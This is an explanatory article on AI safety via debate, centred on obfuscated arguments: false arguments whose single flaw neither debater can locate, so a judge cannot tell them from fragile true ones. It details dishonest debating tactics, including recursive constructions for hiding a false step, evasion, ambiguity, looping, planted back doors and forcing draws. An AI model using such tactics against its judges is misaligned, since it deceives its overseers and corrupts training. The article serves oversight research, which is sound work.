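# Telling obfuscated arguments from true arguments that are hard to check

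## What does AI debate promise, and how does a hidden flaw defeat it?

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot judge directly. Two systems argue about an answer before a judge who knows less than either of them. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is part of scalable oversight, the field that looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for a human to check.

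Developers have people rate a model's outputs, then train the model to produce outputs that earn high ratings. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. A rater given a program too long to read, or a statistical analysis with hundreds of judgement calls, can only go by how the work looks, so the model gets better at producing work that looks right. Debate is meant to address this by rewarding a second, equally capable system for finding what is wrong with the first one's work.

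In the simplest version, both debaters see the question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The debates are needed only during training, since afterwards one can ask a system for its answer directly. Even during training, a model that imitates human verdicts can judge most of the debates. The scheme depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie in this game. Irving and colleagues made this claim central to their proposal and regarded it as an empirical matter.

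### One path through a large argument

Suppose the task is to write a large change to a company's software. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how a debate about it might go. One debater writes the code and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coder traces the function step by step and maintains that the value is right. The reviewer disputes a step that calls a software library, denying that the library behaves as the coder says. The coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the company's servers run a different version than the one documented. A human can then settle the debate by looking up the version number, without reading the code.

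Debate is recursive. A debater splits a claim into subclaims, the opponent disputes one of them, the debater splits that one in turn, and so on until the remaining dispute is small enough for a human to judge. Together, the claims form an argument tree, with the original claim at the top and directly checkable claims at the leaves. A debate follows a single path through this tree, but the judge can learn something about the rest because the opponent chose the path. If a strong opponent with every incentive to find a mistake examines the most suspicious claim and finds nothing, the other claims are probably sound too. The judge could infer very little if a weak or careless opponent found nothing.

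The same procedure works on a problem with an exact answer. Suppose one debater, the claimant, states how many prime numbers there are below 2<sup>100</sup>. Nobody can check that by going through the numbers. But the claimant must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half, and if the total is false, at least one of those two counts is false. The other debater, the challenger, points to a false one, and the claimant splits that half again. After a hundred rounds the dispute concerns a single number. The judge only has to do some additions and test whether that number is prime, which a computer does quickly.

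### What unlimited debaters could settle

Irving and colleagues turned this into a theorem using complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. The important distinction here is between polynomial and exponential growth. For a question of length n = 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps needs about 10<sup>30</sup>. Problems that need exponentially many steps are often intractable, meaning they can be solved in principle but only with far more computation than anyone has. Five classes of yes-or-no question matter here, and each contains the ones above it in the table.

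| Class | What it contains | Counterpart in supervision |
|---|---|---|
| P | Questions a computer can answer in polynomially many steps | The judge answers alone |
| NP | Questions where every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomially many steps | The judge checks one system's worked answer |
| MA | As NP, except that the checker may toss coins and may err with small probability | Debate between debaters with limited computation |
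| PSPACE | Questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs | Debate between debaters with unlimited computation |
| NEXP | Questions where every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponentially many steps, so the proof itself may be exponentially long | Unlimited debaters who may also cross-examine each other |

The 2018 theorem covers the PSPACE row. For any problem in that class one can choose a judge that runs in polynomial time, such that perfect play in a debate of polynomially many turns yields the right answer. The proof is short. Every PSPACE question q can take the form

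∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

which reads: there is an opening statement x₀ such that, for every reply x₁, there is a further statement x₂, and so on, at the end of which the judge H says yes. That is already a description of a debate. One side chooses the "there is" moves and the other the "for every" moves, and the side arguing for "yes" can force a win exactly when "yes" is correct. PSPACE is large. It takes in perfect play in any board game with a polynomial limit on turns, and the outcome of a simulation that runs for exponentially many steps, provided that its state stays small.

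Barnes, Christiano and colleagues later added cross-examination to debate, as described in *Writeup*, an account of research at OpenAI in late 2019. A debater can question a copy of its opponent saved from earlier in the debate. The copy has no access to the later argument, so it cannot change what a word means to fit that argument. In theory, cross-examination extends the reach of debate from PSPACE to NEXP.

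Irving and colleagues called these results analogies and did not expect any trainable system to reach all of PSPACE. But they hoped that, as in the theorem, a weak judge need not hold back a strong system, and that the limits would come from the models and the skill of the people training them.

### Debaters who cannot find the mistake

The proof leaves out how the challenger knows which half of the range has the false count. The challenger has unlimited computation, so it can do the count itself. The honest claimant needs unlimited computation too, because it must supply true counts at every stage. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras single out this assumption in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. In the original framework, the honest side has to simulate AI systems for an exponential number of steps, which no real system can do.

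Barnes and colleagues worked out what happens to the counting debate without it. In their example, both debaters can count exactly in short ranges, but in long ranges they rely on an estimate that is right on average and slightly off in any given case. They also happen to know the true total for one very long range, and the claimant overstates that total by 1,000. The claimant defends the false figure by raising its estimates for the two halves equally until they add up to it, so each half is about 500 too high. The challenger knows that the total is false but has only the same estimates, so it cannot tell which half is worse and picks one at random. As the debaters keep halving the range, the excess in the disputed part shrinks to 250, then 125. After ten rounds it is about one, and after thirty the disputed range has roughly one chance in a million of containing any error. When the debaters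 reach a range short enough to count, the claimant's number for it is almost certainly correct, and the judge awards the claimant the debate.

Factoring shows the same problem more clearly, without depending on an estimate good enough to spread the error thinly. Using a fast test, both debaters can learn that a large number is not prime without learning what divides it. A claimant who insists that it is prime can split the possible divisors into intervals and assert that each interval contains no divisor. The challenger knows that at least one of these assertions is false, but to point to a false one, it would have to find a factor. The security of RSA encryption relies on that being infeasible for numbers of the right kind.

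So for the recursion to work, the challenger must know where the flaw is as well as that the claim is false. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Beth Barnes explained that her group's debate rules rely on the debaters' knowledge of where the mistake is, because a judge would have to guess. Under those rules, a debater loses a small part of its score each time it chooses which part of the argument to examine next, and an honest debater regains what it lost when it reaches the flaw. A challenger who cannot locate the flaw keeps losing points and probably never reaches it.

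Barnes and Christiano had hoped that a model with limited computation but clever internal shortcuts could unpack just the relevant parts of an enormous argument for the judge. By 2020, in *Debate update*, they had come to think this too optimistic. They concluded that if the honest debater has limited computation, the judge can trust roughly those conclusions that the debater's own computation could verify. In the complexity analogy, that means debate reaches only MA, a large drop from NEXP. Protocols that make a debater write out every step stay within that limit on purpose, which makes the arguments longer.

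### Two arguments and two errors

The claimant's case in the counting debate is an obfuscated argument. In such an argument, as Barnes and Christiano define it, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the argument goes wrong. It fails because of a small number of bad steps, and it is so large that an unguided search is unlikely to find one. The honest debater's best reply is therefore the weak one that any given step has a small chance of being wrong. Here, a debater "knows" an answer if it reliably gives the right one when asked. It may have learned to do so from thousands of similar cases without having any argument it could show to a judge.

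A fragile honest argument is the true counterpart of an obfuscated argument. Every step holds, and both debaters know that the conclusion is correct. But the argument is conjunctive, meaning that it fails if any step is wrong, and it is also too large for anyone to search for errors. Here the challenger is dishonest and claims that there must be a mistake somewhere, but that they can't find it.

In the software example, a change might have a million small steps, each of which has to be right. Either every step is right, or one is wrong and nobody knows which. A judge who checks a thousand steps at random has a one in a thousand chance of finding the error if there is one. The judge still has to rule, and could wrongly accept the obfuscated argument or wrongly reject the fragile honest one.

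Each of these errors breaks one of two guarantees that theorists ask of any debate protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) defines both. Completeness means that if the original claim is correct, the claimant can always win by arguing honestly, whatever the challenger does. A judge who rejects fragile honest arguments breaks this guarantee. Soundness means that if the claim is incorrect, an honest challenger can win with overwhelming probability, whatever the claimant does. A judge who accepts obfuscated arguments breaks soundness.

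Either guarantee is easy to secure by giving up the other. In the 2019 framework, Barnes and colleagues had the judge treat an argument as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it. Fragile honest arguments do well under that rule, but so do obfuscated ones. Under the reverse rule, a long argument fails as soon as the opponent says it probably contains a mistake. This stops obfuscated arguments but lets any dishonest challenger defeat a true claim.

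For a single verdict, accepting a false argument is worse than rejecting a true one. Irving and colleagues judged that an honest admission of ignorance does no harm, while a successful lie could be disastrous. They also saw that debate becomes useless if the best move is always to argue that nobody can be certain of anything. The difference between the two errors narrows during training, because each verdict also affects how the system behaves later. Accepting obfuscated arguments teaches it that a long enough defence of a falsehood can win a debate, while rejecting fragile honest arguments teaches it to withhold true answers that it cannot support in any other way. The problem also arises in practice, since people who debated physics questions for Barnes and Christiano could build obfuscated arguments for the wrong answers. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British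 government's AI Security Institute, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things still missing before debate could ensure that training rewards what its designers want.

### Flaws that the arguer knows about

A debater who makes an obfuscated argument knows no better than the opponent where its flaw is. People often speak of a hidden flaw as if the dishonest debater had hidden it, and sometimes that is true. For example, a coding debater could slip a back door into a software change and know the exact line.

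When a debater plants a flaw in its argument, its computation contains the flaw's location. Irving and colleagues suggested giving each debater access to the other's activations (the internal values a neural network computes) from earlier turns. They expected this to make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. Barnes and colleagues similarly assumed that the two debaters are copies of one model and that each knows whatever the other knows. If that holds, the challenger can point directly to the flaw.

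Being copies may not be enough. A debater that picks two large primes at random and multiplies them knows the factors of the product, but a copy with the same training does not, because it didn't make the choice. Unless the challenger can see the activations or working notes that record the choice, its search for the flaw is as hopeless as if nobody had planted it. Access to the other debater's computation is therefore a remedy for planted flaws, to the extent that anyone can provide it. With an obfuscated argument, the same access would reveal at most that the claimant does not believe its own conclusion. The challenger already knew that the conclusion was false, and it still has no faulty step to show the judge.

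## Why do the two kinds of argument look the same to a judge?

A challenger who can't identify a faulty step can still tell the judge that there must be one somewhere. This doesn't help the judge, because an honest challenger can say it about a flawed argument and a dishonest challenger can say it about an argument in which every step is right. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that they saw no way for a judge to tell these two situations apart.

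Barnes and Christiano did not prove that a judge has no way to tell the two kinds of argument apart. They argue from what the judge hears and from a method for building obfuscated arguments, which they illustrate with examples. Irving and others had warned years earlier that the best play in a debate might be intractable. Barnes and Christiano added that people debating in ordinary language can often create this intractability on purpose, and that the result looks much like honest play. This suggests a general dishonest strategy, not one limited to a few odd questions. The problem was still open in 2026, when Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that their protocol cannot separate delicate true arguments from false ones and therefore rejects both.

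### One exchange, two situations

Suppose a claimant presents an argument of a thousand steps. The challenger says it contains a mistake but can't say where, and the claimant answers that a mistake is very unlikely. The judge asks the challenger to name the step it doubts most. The challenger has no reason to doubt one step more than another, so it picks one at random, and that step turns out to be correct. The challenger replies that it expected this, since nearly all the steps are correct.

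This exchange can take place in either of two situations.

| | Obfuscated argument | Fragile honest argument |
|---|---|---|
| What both debaters know | The conclusion is false | The conclusion is true |
| What the claimant says | A flaw is so unlikely that the judge should trust the argument | The same |
| What the challenger says | There is probably a flaw, but I can't find it | The same |
| Who is being dishonest | The claimant | The challenger |
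| What the judge finds on checking a step | It is almost always correct | It is always correct |

The judge sees only what the debaters say and how the checks turn out. The debaters say the same things in both cases, and it takes a great many checks to tell an argument whose checks always pass from one whose checks almost always pass. Barnes and Christiano also looked for signs of obfuscation, such as length, but found that honest arguments can share them.

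An honest claimant would give a shorter argument if it had one. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they could not, in any reasonable time, write an argument that would justify the same confidence and that a layperson could verify step by step. Experts think in concepts that compress the argument, and they trust those concepts partly because they have worked before. Without them, the argument becomes long, and it may become so unlike the experts' own thinking that they would not notice an error in it. An AI system that has learned its own shortcuts from data would be in the same position.

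A dishonest debater may not need to win. UK AISI describes obfuscated arguments as a way to force a draw. In her 2021 interview with Filan, Barnes said forced draws worried her group as much as dishonest wins, because debate is unusable if every debate ends in a draw.

### What a clean check is worth

A judge with some time to spare could check steps at random. Take the argument of 1,000 steps, and suppose the judge thinks it equally likely that all of them are right or that exactly one is wrong. The judge checks 100 steps and finds nothing. If the argument is sound, that result was certain. If one step is wrong, the flaw had a 900 in 1,000 chance of being among the steps left unread. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the argument is sound is now

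0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 1 / 1.9 ≈ 0.53

Reading a tenth of the argument has raised the judge's confidence from 50% to about 53%. In general, a judge who starts at 50% and finds no flaw in k of n steps ends up with a confidence of 1 / (2 − k/n). Checking half the steps raises confidence to 67%, and reaching 95% requires checking 948 of 1,000 steps. For a software change with a million steps, 1,000 checks would raise confidence from 50% to about 50.03%.

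The result depends heavily on how many flaws a false argument must have. If it had to contain ten, a judge who found none in the same 100 checks would be about 74% sure the argument was true. If it had to contain 100, the checks would miss every flaw only about once in 68,000 tries, so a judge who found none would be more than 99.99% sure. Finding none in just 28 checks would then be enough to make the judge 95% sure.

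Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge may be able to trust an argument only if a random search would turn up its flaws. That can be because the argument is short enough to check nearly all of it, or because it is robust enough that only many flaws together could make it fail. A fragile honest argument has neither advantage. It need not be a chain in which literally every step must hold, either. In an example from Li and colleagues, a claim depends on whether most of 99 published papers support it, and the claimant says that 50 do. One bad paper among the 50 overturns the claim. (They also prove a general lower bound on the checking that such arguments require.)

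These figures are for a judge who never errs. A judge who always recognizes the real flaw, but also wrongly objects to one sound step in every hundred, will object at least once in 100 checks 63% of the time if the argument is sound and 67% of the time if it has one flaw. An objection is therefore very weak evidence of a flaw. If the argument had even odds of being sound before the checks, it is still about 49% likely to be sound after an objection.

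Finer scoring helps less than one might expect. Barnes and Christiano had their debaters attach probabilities to claims, and saw that simply naming a winner would then reward overconfidence. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, then in 98 cases out of 100 a debater who says 99.99% will look better than one who says 98%. They therefore adopted a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster does best on average by stating its real probabilities. One such rule scores each debater by the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome.

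In the obfuscated argument with one flaw in 1,000 steps, the honest challenger gives a randomly chosen step a 99.9% chance of being right, and the claimant says 99.99%. Under that rule, the claimant comes out ahead by 0.0009 in the 999 cases out of 1,000 where the step is right. In the remaining case the judge has hit the flaw, and the challenger comes out ahead by 2.3. The challenger is ahead by an average of 0.0014 per debate, so the rule favours the honest side. But almost every debate ends in a tiny gain for the claimant, as it would if the argument were sound. Training would need roughly a thousand such debates before the flaw came up once.

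### Would the challenger have found a flaw?

The judge also knows that a capable, motivated challenger has failed to point out a mistake. How much this should raise the judge's confidence depends on q, the chance that the challenger would have found a flaw if there were one. If the judge starts at even odds, the challenger's failure raises the probability that the argument is sound to 1 / (2 − q). The hundred random checks amount to a q of 0.1. If the judge knew that q was 0.99, the failure alone would make the argument 99% likely to be sound, however long the argument was.

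For this reason, Barnes and Christiano add a condition to their definition. The two kinds of argument are hard to distinguish only if the honest debater cannot convince the judge that the opponent should have been able to demonstrate a flaw. This can happen because the opponent really could not have found a flaw, or because the honest debater does not know whether the opponent could have. The honest debater might also know this, but only from experience with many similar cases, and be unable to turn that experience into an argument the judge can follow.

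Claiming a high q does not help by itself, because a debater making an obfuscated argument can claim one too. The debate then turns to whether the challenger could have found a flaw, which the judge may find no easier to settle than the original question. A comment on Barnes and Christiano's post adds that an obfuscated argument only has to look acceptable to the judge. The opposing expert may find it suspicious, but that doesn't help unless the expert can explain why.

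### An argument with exactly one false step

Hiding a false step takes little skill, as Barnes and Christiano show with an example from formal logic. A claimant wants to defend a statement F, which is false. It picks another statement, A, which as far as either debater can tell has a 50% chance of being true. Then it makes two claims:

- A
- A ⇒ F (if A is true, then F is true)

Together, A and A ⇒ F imply F. In formal logic, an implication is false only when its premise is true and its conclusion is false. Since F is false, A ⇒ F is true exactly when A is false. So exactly one of the two claims is false, and a debater can't tell which without knowing whether A is true.

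Barnes and Christiano's rules let a debater's answers depend on the opponent's earlier claims, so the challenger can give A a 50% chance of being true, and A ⇒ F a 0% chance if A is true. The judge then knows that the challenger thinks the two claims cannot both be true, but not which one to examine.

The claimant now defends each claim by the same method, using two more fifty-fifty statements, B and C. In support of A, it claims

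- B ⇒ A
- (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

and in support of A ⇒ F, it claims

- C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Each pair implies the claim above it. The argument tree now has four leaves, and checking the cases shows that exactly one leaf is false.

Suppose A is true. Then both leaves supporting A are true, because an implication with a true conclusion is always true. But A ⇒ F is false. If C is true, C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) has a true premise and a false conclusion, so it is false. The longer leaf has that false statement as its premise, so it is true. If C is false, C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) is true, and the longer leaf is false because it has that true statement as its premise and a false conclusion.

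Suppose instead that A is false. Then A ⇒ F is true, and so are both leaves supporting it. Among the leaves supporting A, the leaf B ⇒ A is false if B is true, and the leaf (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A is false if B is false.

| A | B | C | The only false leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Either | True | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| True | Either | False | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| False | True | Either | B ⇒ A |
| False | False | Either | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |

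If A, B and C are like independent coin tosses to both debaters, each row has a probability of one in four, so each leaf is equally likely to be the false one.

The claimant can keep splitting indefinitely, replacing any claim X with Y ⇒ X and (Y ⇒ X) ⇒ X, where Y is a new statement that is equally likely to be true or false. If X is true, both replacements are true, and if X is false, exactly one is false, depending on Y. Each further level therefore doubles the number of leaves but keeps exactly one false, which halves the chance that any given leaf is the false one. After m levels that chance is 1 in 2<sup>m</sup>, or 1 in 1,024 for ten levels and about one in a million for twenty. If F were true, an honest claimant could split it in the same way from the start, and every leaf would be true.

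The construction falls short as a model of debate because its leaves get longer with each level without getting easier to judge. The leaf (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A still contains A, whose truth nobody knows. In a real debate, the leaves have to be claims that a human can assess.

Barnes and Christiano therefore also describe a looser procedure for ordinary language. The claimant starts with an answer it has to defend, whether or not it is true. It chooses a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge takes it for granted. The claimant argues that the subclaim is true and implies the answer, then repeats the procedure many times. By the end, it is either defending something true or has gathered so many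 plausible falsehoods that the false answer follows easily from them.

The claimant may not know which of these has happened. They can use the same procedure to defend a true answer or a false one, so there is good reason to doubt that the form of an argument will reveal whether the answer is true.

A judge who cannot locate the flaw also loses the efficiency that made debate attractive. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives an example. Suppose an AI system's reasoning takes 1,000 steps, each of which takes another 1,000 steps to explain to a human. If the challenger can identify the faulty step, the claimant writes out the 1,000 steps of the reasoning and the 1,000 behind the disputed step, or 2,000 in all. If exactly one step is wrong and neither debater knows which, the challenger has to go through all one million steps or, according to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical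 AGI Safety and Security* (2025), guess at random.

### The number nobody can factor

Barnes and Christiano's other example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. RSA Laboratories published it as a challenge, and nobody has publicly factored it. In late November 2026, rumours spread that an American AI lab had broken encryption based on numbers of this size, but they did not prove true, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. In September, an Anthropic engineer had used the AI model Claude to help break an 896-bit RSA challenge, but this took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips and produced no faster method of attack. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the AI labs' recent cryptography research had not broken RSA-2048.

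The debate is about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater runs a fast primality test, which shows that the number is composite (not prime). A simple version of the test relies on Fermat's theorem that if N is prime and a is a whole number from 1 to N − 1, then dividing a<sup>N−1</sup> by N leaves a remainder of 1. Finding a single a that leaves a different remainder proves that N is composite, without producing a factor. To support the test, the honest debater claims that a certain lemma is true and that it implies the test is always right when it calls a number composite.

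The dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no such factors. It picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it, choosing X so that both claims seem about equally likely to be true. As in the earlier factoring example, the honest debater cannot tell which claim is false. If it always could, it could do the same for smaller and smaller ranges until it found the smaller of the two primes and factored the number. That prime has at most 1,024 binary digits, so about a thousand rounds would be enough.

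The honest debater can only answer that its own proof is good, so one of the two claims must be wrong. But the dishonest debater can equally say that the primality proof must contain an error somewhere. As the debaters expand either argument, they end up at a statement that one of them calls correct and the other calls very probably correct. That statement is wrong only in the dishonest argument, and only in the very rare case that the debaters have landed on a factor.

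Under the debate rules they had, Barnes and Christiano saw no reliable way for a judge to tell the arguments apart except by checking enough of the honest one to be sure that none of its steps was wrong. A judge who can do that much checking has little need for a debate, since both debaters could write out their proofs in full and submit them to a checker.

Barnes and Christiano warn, however, that this pair would probably not trouble a real debate, because the two arguments look very different. A primality proof is short, and a mistake in it would be much easier to find than the factors of RSA-2048. Failing to find a mistake is therefore good evidence that there isn't one, while failing to find a factor is no evidence that there are none, since nobody would be expected to find one. In the terms used above, q is high for the proof and close to zero for the claim about factors. The honest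 debater may well be able to explain this to the judge, so the further condition fails. Judges could also learn to reject any argument that can be refuted only by solving a problem known to be intractable.

The RSA case is easy because mathematicians know from decades of trying how hard it is to factor large numbers, and because a short proof counters the false claim. A judge has neither advantage on most practical questions. Barnes and Christiano point out that even in mathematics people have believed incorrect proofs for years. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the faulty step only eleven years later. The theorem turned out to be true, but Kempe's readers had missed a flaw in an argument much shorter than those at issue in debate.

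Barnes told Filan that an obfuscated argument could just be a series of confusing claims about physics, one of which must be wrong. It doesn't have to pose anything like a cryptographic puzzle. She thought she might notice if an argument about mechanics took a suspiciously complicated route, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. Debate is meant for judges in that position. After coming up with a number of obfuscated arguments and looking them over, her group thought a debater could become good at producing them with practice. But she added that the group had not shown this robustly by experiment, or in a way that should necessarily convince other people.

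## Does the problem appear in real debates?

Most of the practical evidence comes from physics debates that Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues at OpenAI ran in 2019 and 2020. Two people who understood the physics stood in for highly capable AI debaters, one defending the right answer and the other a clearly worse one. A third person, who knew less physics, had to decide between them.

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need a careful grasp of concepts but little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight of water. Barnes and colleagues looked for questions that attentive judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right, and that no single decisive argument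 could settle. They had trouble with a question about slinkies, because videos showed how a slinky behaves but nobody on the team could easily explain why.

At first the group planned to show transcripts of free-form debates to crowdworkers and compare their accuracy with that of judges who had seen no debate. The workers tended to rush, but the debates also failed to work reliably with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. So the group adopted a much stricter standard. Judges should find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes, and everyone involved should feel that dishonest answers were at a fundamental disadvantage.

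When a later batch of online judges also did poorly, Barnes and Christiano introduced a screening test. Judges had to get all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong. The second condition kept out people who knew too much physics to need a debate.

### Blocking the easier tricks

The group had to deal with several cruder kinds of dishonesty before obfuscated arguments became the main obstacle. In one free-form debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the answer would still hold if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater understood the question but pretended not to, and asked a new question to take control of the conversation. The judge had trouble keeping track of which objections the debaters had answered.

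| Dishonest tactic | How it works | Rule that the group added |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The debater ignores awkward questions or changes the subject | Debaters state separate claims and objections, and the next round deals with only one of them |
| Misleading implication | Every claim is true, but together they suggest a wrong answer | The opponent can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
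| Ambiguity | The debater picks whichever meaning is convenient later on | The opponent can cross-examine a copy of the debater from before the dispute |
| Looping | The debater keeps steering the debate back to the same point | Choosing the next point costs a small part of the debater's score |

In a question about icebergs, the dishonest debater exploited an ambiguous term. "The iceberg" meant the ice together with its air bubble in one part of the argument and only the ice in another, which changed how much of it was under water. Cross-examination catches this by questioning a copy of the debater saved at the disputed statement, but nobody can save a copy of a human. Instead, the group had a teammate read the debate only up to that statement and then answer for the debater.

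None of these rules stopped obfuscated arguments. Barnes told Filan that her group thought it had fixed problems like ambiguity by adjusting the rules, but that obfuscated arguments would need a completely different approach. Debaters also used the tactic in free-form debates, but Barnes and Christiano found it harder to say how much it helped there, because a dishonest debater has many easier options. An experiment with loose rules could therefore miss the problem because the debaters never need the tactic.

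### A dishonest tree and an honest one

Barnes and Christiano published dishonest argument trees for three questions, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. In one of them, the dishonest debater has to defend the answer "It speeds up". The debater poses two subquestions and answers yes to both, which together is supposed to imply that answer. Each yes rests on further subquestions, and so on down the tree. Somewhere in the tree, either an answer is clearly wrong or a set of answers fails to support the one above. Barnes and Christiano could not tell at any of the early forks which half contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it without checking every node.

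A reader of the ball example noticed that the honest debater had doubted every part of the argument equally. Someone who knew only that the conclusion was false would have assigned the same probabilities.

Barnes and Christiano drew part of an honest tree for a question they called "Switch". The tree already had around 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded. The largest disagreement at any leaf was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%, so a dishonest challenger can attack the tree without saying anything that sounds unreasonable. If an argument has 30 independent steps and each is 96% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only 29%.

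The judge often needs to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater at such a leaf, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. The logarithmic scoring rule shows roughly how such a high threshold can arise. Suppose the honest debater gives a step a 99.9% chance of being right and the challenger gives it 96%. The honest debater scores better only if the judge puts the chance above about 98.9%, so a judge who is 97% sure of a true statement would side with the dishonest debater.

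People rarely judge single steps of an argument consistently when they cannot see the whole. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a separate 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

A second honest tree, about three icebergs, had more than 20 nodes and had reached a leaf in only one branch. The honest debater would probably have lost one of the claims in it if the judge had ruled on that claim. To repair the argument, the debater would have had to account for all the forces on the iceberg: gravity, buoyancy in water and buoyancy in air. So the honest argument had a true conclusion, but it was long, needed every part to hold, and had one weak part.

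### How far to trust the physics debates

Barnes and Christiano gave no figure for how often obfuscated arguments beat honest debaters. A reader asked whether they had shown the transcripts to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, and was told that nobody had done so systematically. This is a serious gap, because if a second physicist could have quickly identified the wrong half of an argument tree, the argument was just a bad one that confused the people present rather than an obfuscated one.

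But the same reply included a warning that people may not be naturally good at constructing such arguments, and that AI models might be better at it. So even if other experts had found every flaw, that would not have shown that debates between AI systems are safe from the problem.

Barnes later wrote, in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a post about a newer debate protocol, that the honest debaters in her experiments may not have used the right tactics. She thought they might have built sturdier arguments by relying more on independent lines of evidence. The three-icebergs tree is consistent with this, since part of it needed rebuilding. She also found it plausible that the general method for constructing obfuscated arguments fails under fairly weak assumptions about what the debaters know.

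The debates still make it likely that the problem can occur in ordinary-language arguments about mechanics. The group spent more than a year trying to make honesty win, improving the rules as it went, and ended up with a dishonest strategy it could not beat. The experiments don't show how often the problem would occur or whether a better honest debater could usually avoid it.

### Debates over a hidden passage

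Much of the work that followed tested a different problem, often one in which the debaters argued about a long passage they had read and the judge saw only the short quotes they chose to reveal. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) trace the results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Short debates over such passages did not help judges in 2022. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate did better than consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger AI models also helped weaker judges, especially when the debaters were more persuasive. The same year, Kenton and colleagues found that when no text was hidden, judges did not consistently do better with debate than on their own.

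In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), models learned to debate by playing against themselves, which made judges more accurate. An earlier attempt to train debaters had produced no significant gain.

Hiding a passage from the judge makes a question hard for the judge but not for the debaters, who can both read the whole text. If an answer is false, something in the passage usually conflicts with it, so the honest debater can find the relevant line and quote it to the judge. In an obfuscated argument, neither the judge nor the honest debater knows where the flaw is, so the honest debater has no line to quote.

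Zhang and colleagues note that many of the judges' errors in the 2023 consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A consultant who does this knows what to hide, and an opponent with the same text can reveal it. Debate's success against this kind of dishonesty is encouraging, but it is only weak evidence of how debate would handle flaws that neither side can locate.

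Barnes's group tried hidden-text debates in 2019 and moved to physics partly so that judges would have to cope with unfamiliar and confusing concepts. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly call missing information a poor substitute for a gap in ability, since a sophisticated lie can mislead even a judge who knows the subject.

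Researchers had a practical reason to choose easier tasks. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, training can't get started on a task that is too complex for current systems, while ordinary training on human ratings already handles simple tasks well. Debate should show its advantage on tasks between these extremes, where there is a large space of possibilities to explore. Obfuscated arguments also need long reasoning, so experiments on easy tasks would tend to miss both debate's advantage and the obfuscation problem.

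### What would count as a fair test?

In the 2025 discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving wrote that experiments since the original debate paper had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". He thought this had also discouraged detailed empirical work on the problem.

Barnes asked for well-trained, well-informed human judges who engage deeply with each debate. She also wanted experimenters to test whether judges reach the right answer very reliably, instead of whether debate beats some baseline by a statistically significant margin. Testing for a significant margin requires many debates, she argued, so each one has to be cheap and therefore shallow.

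A rough calculation supports her. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 55% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs about 1,500 verdicts with debate and another 1,500 without. Few teams could pay for 3,000 careful readings of long physics arguments. Testing a protocol that really works takes far fewer verdicts. If judges were right only 90% of the time, they would get 29 verdicts in a row right less than once in 20 tries, so such a run is decent evidence that their accuracy is above 90%. Experimenters can also learn more from a single debate that a good judge gets wrong for an interesting reason than from a small shift in average accuracy.

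The problem itself is also a reason to demand high reliability. A dishonest strategy that is rare in ordinary debates may still eventually emerge from training, because training rewards whatever wins. Average results from debates in which nobody tried hard to cheat would not reveal it.

### Human and AI judges in 2026

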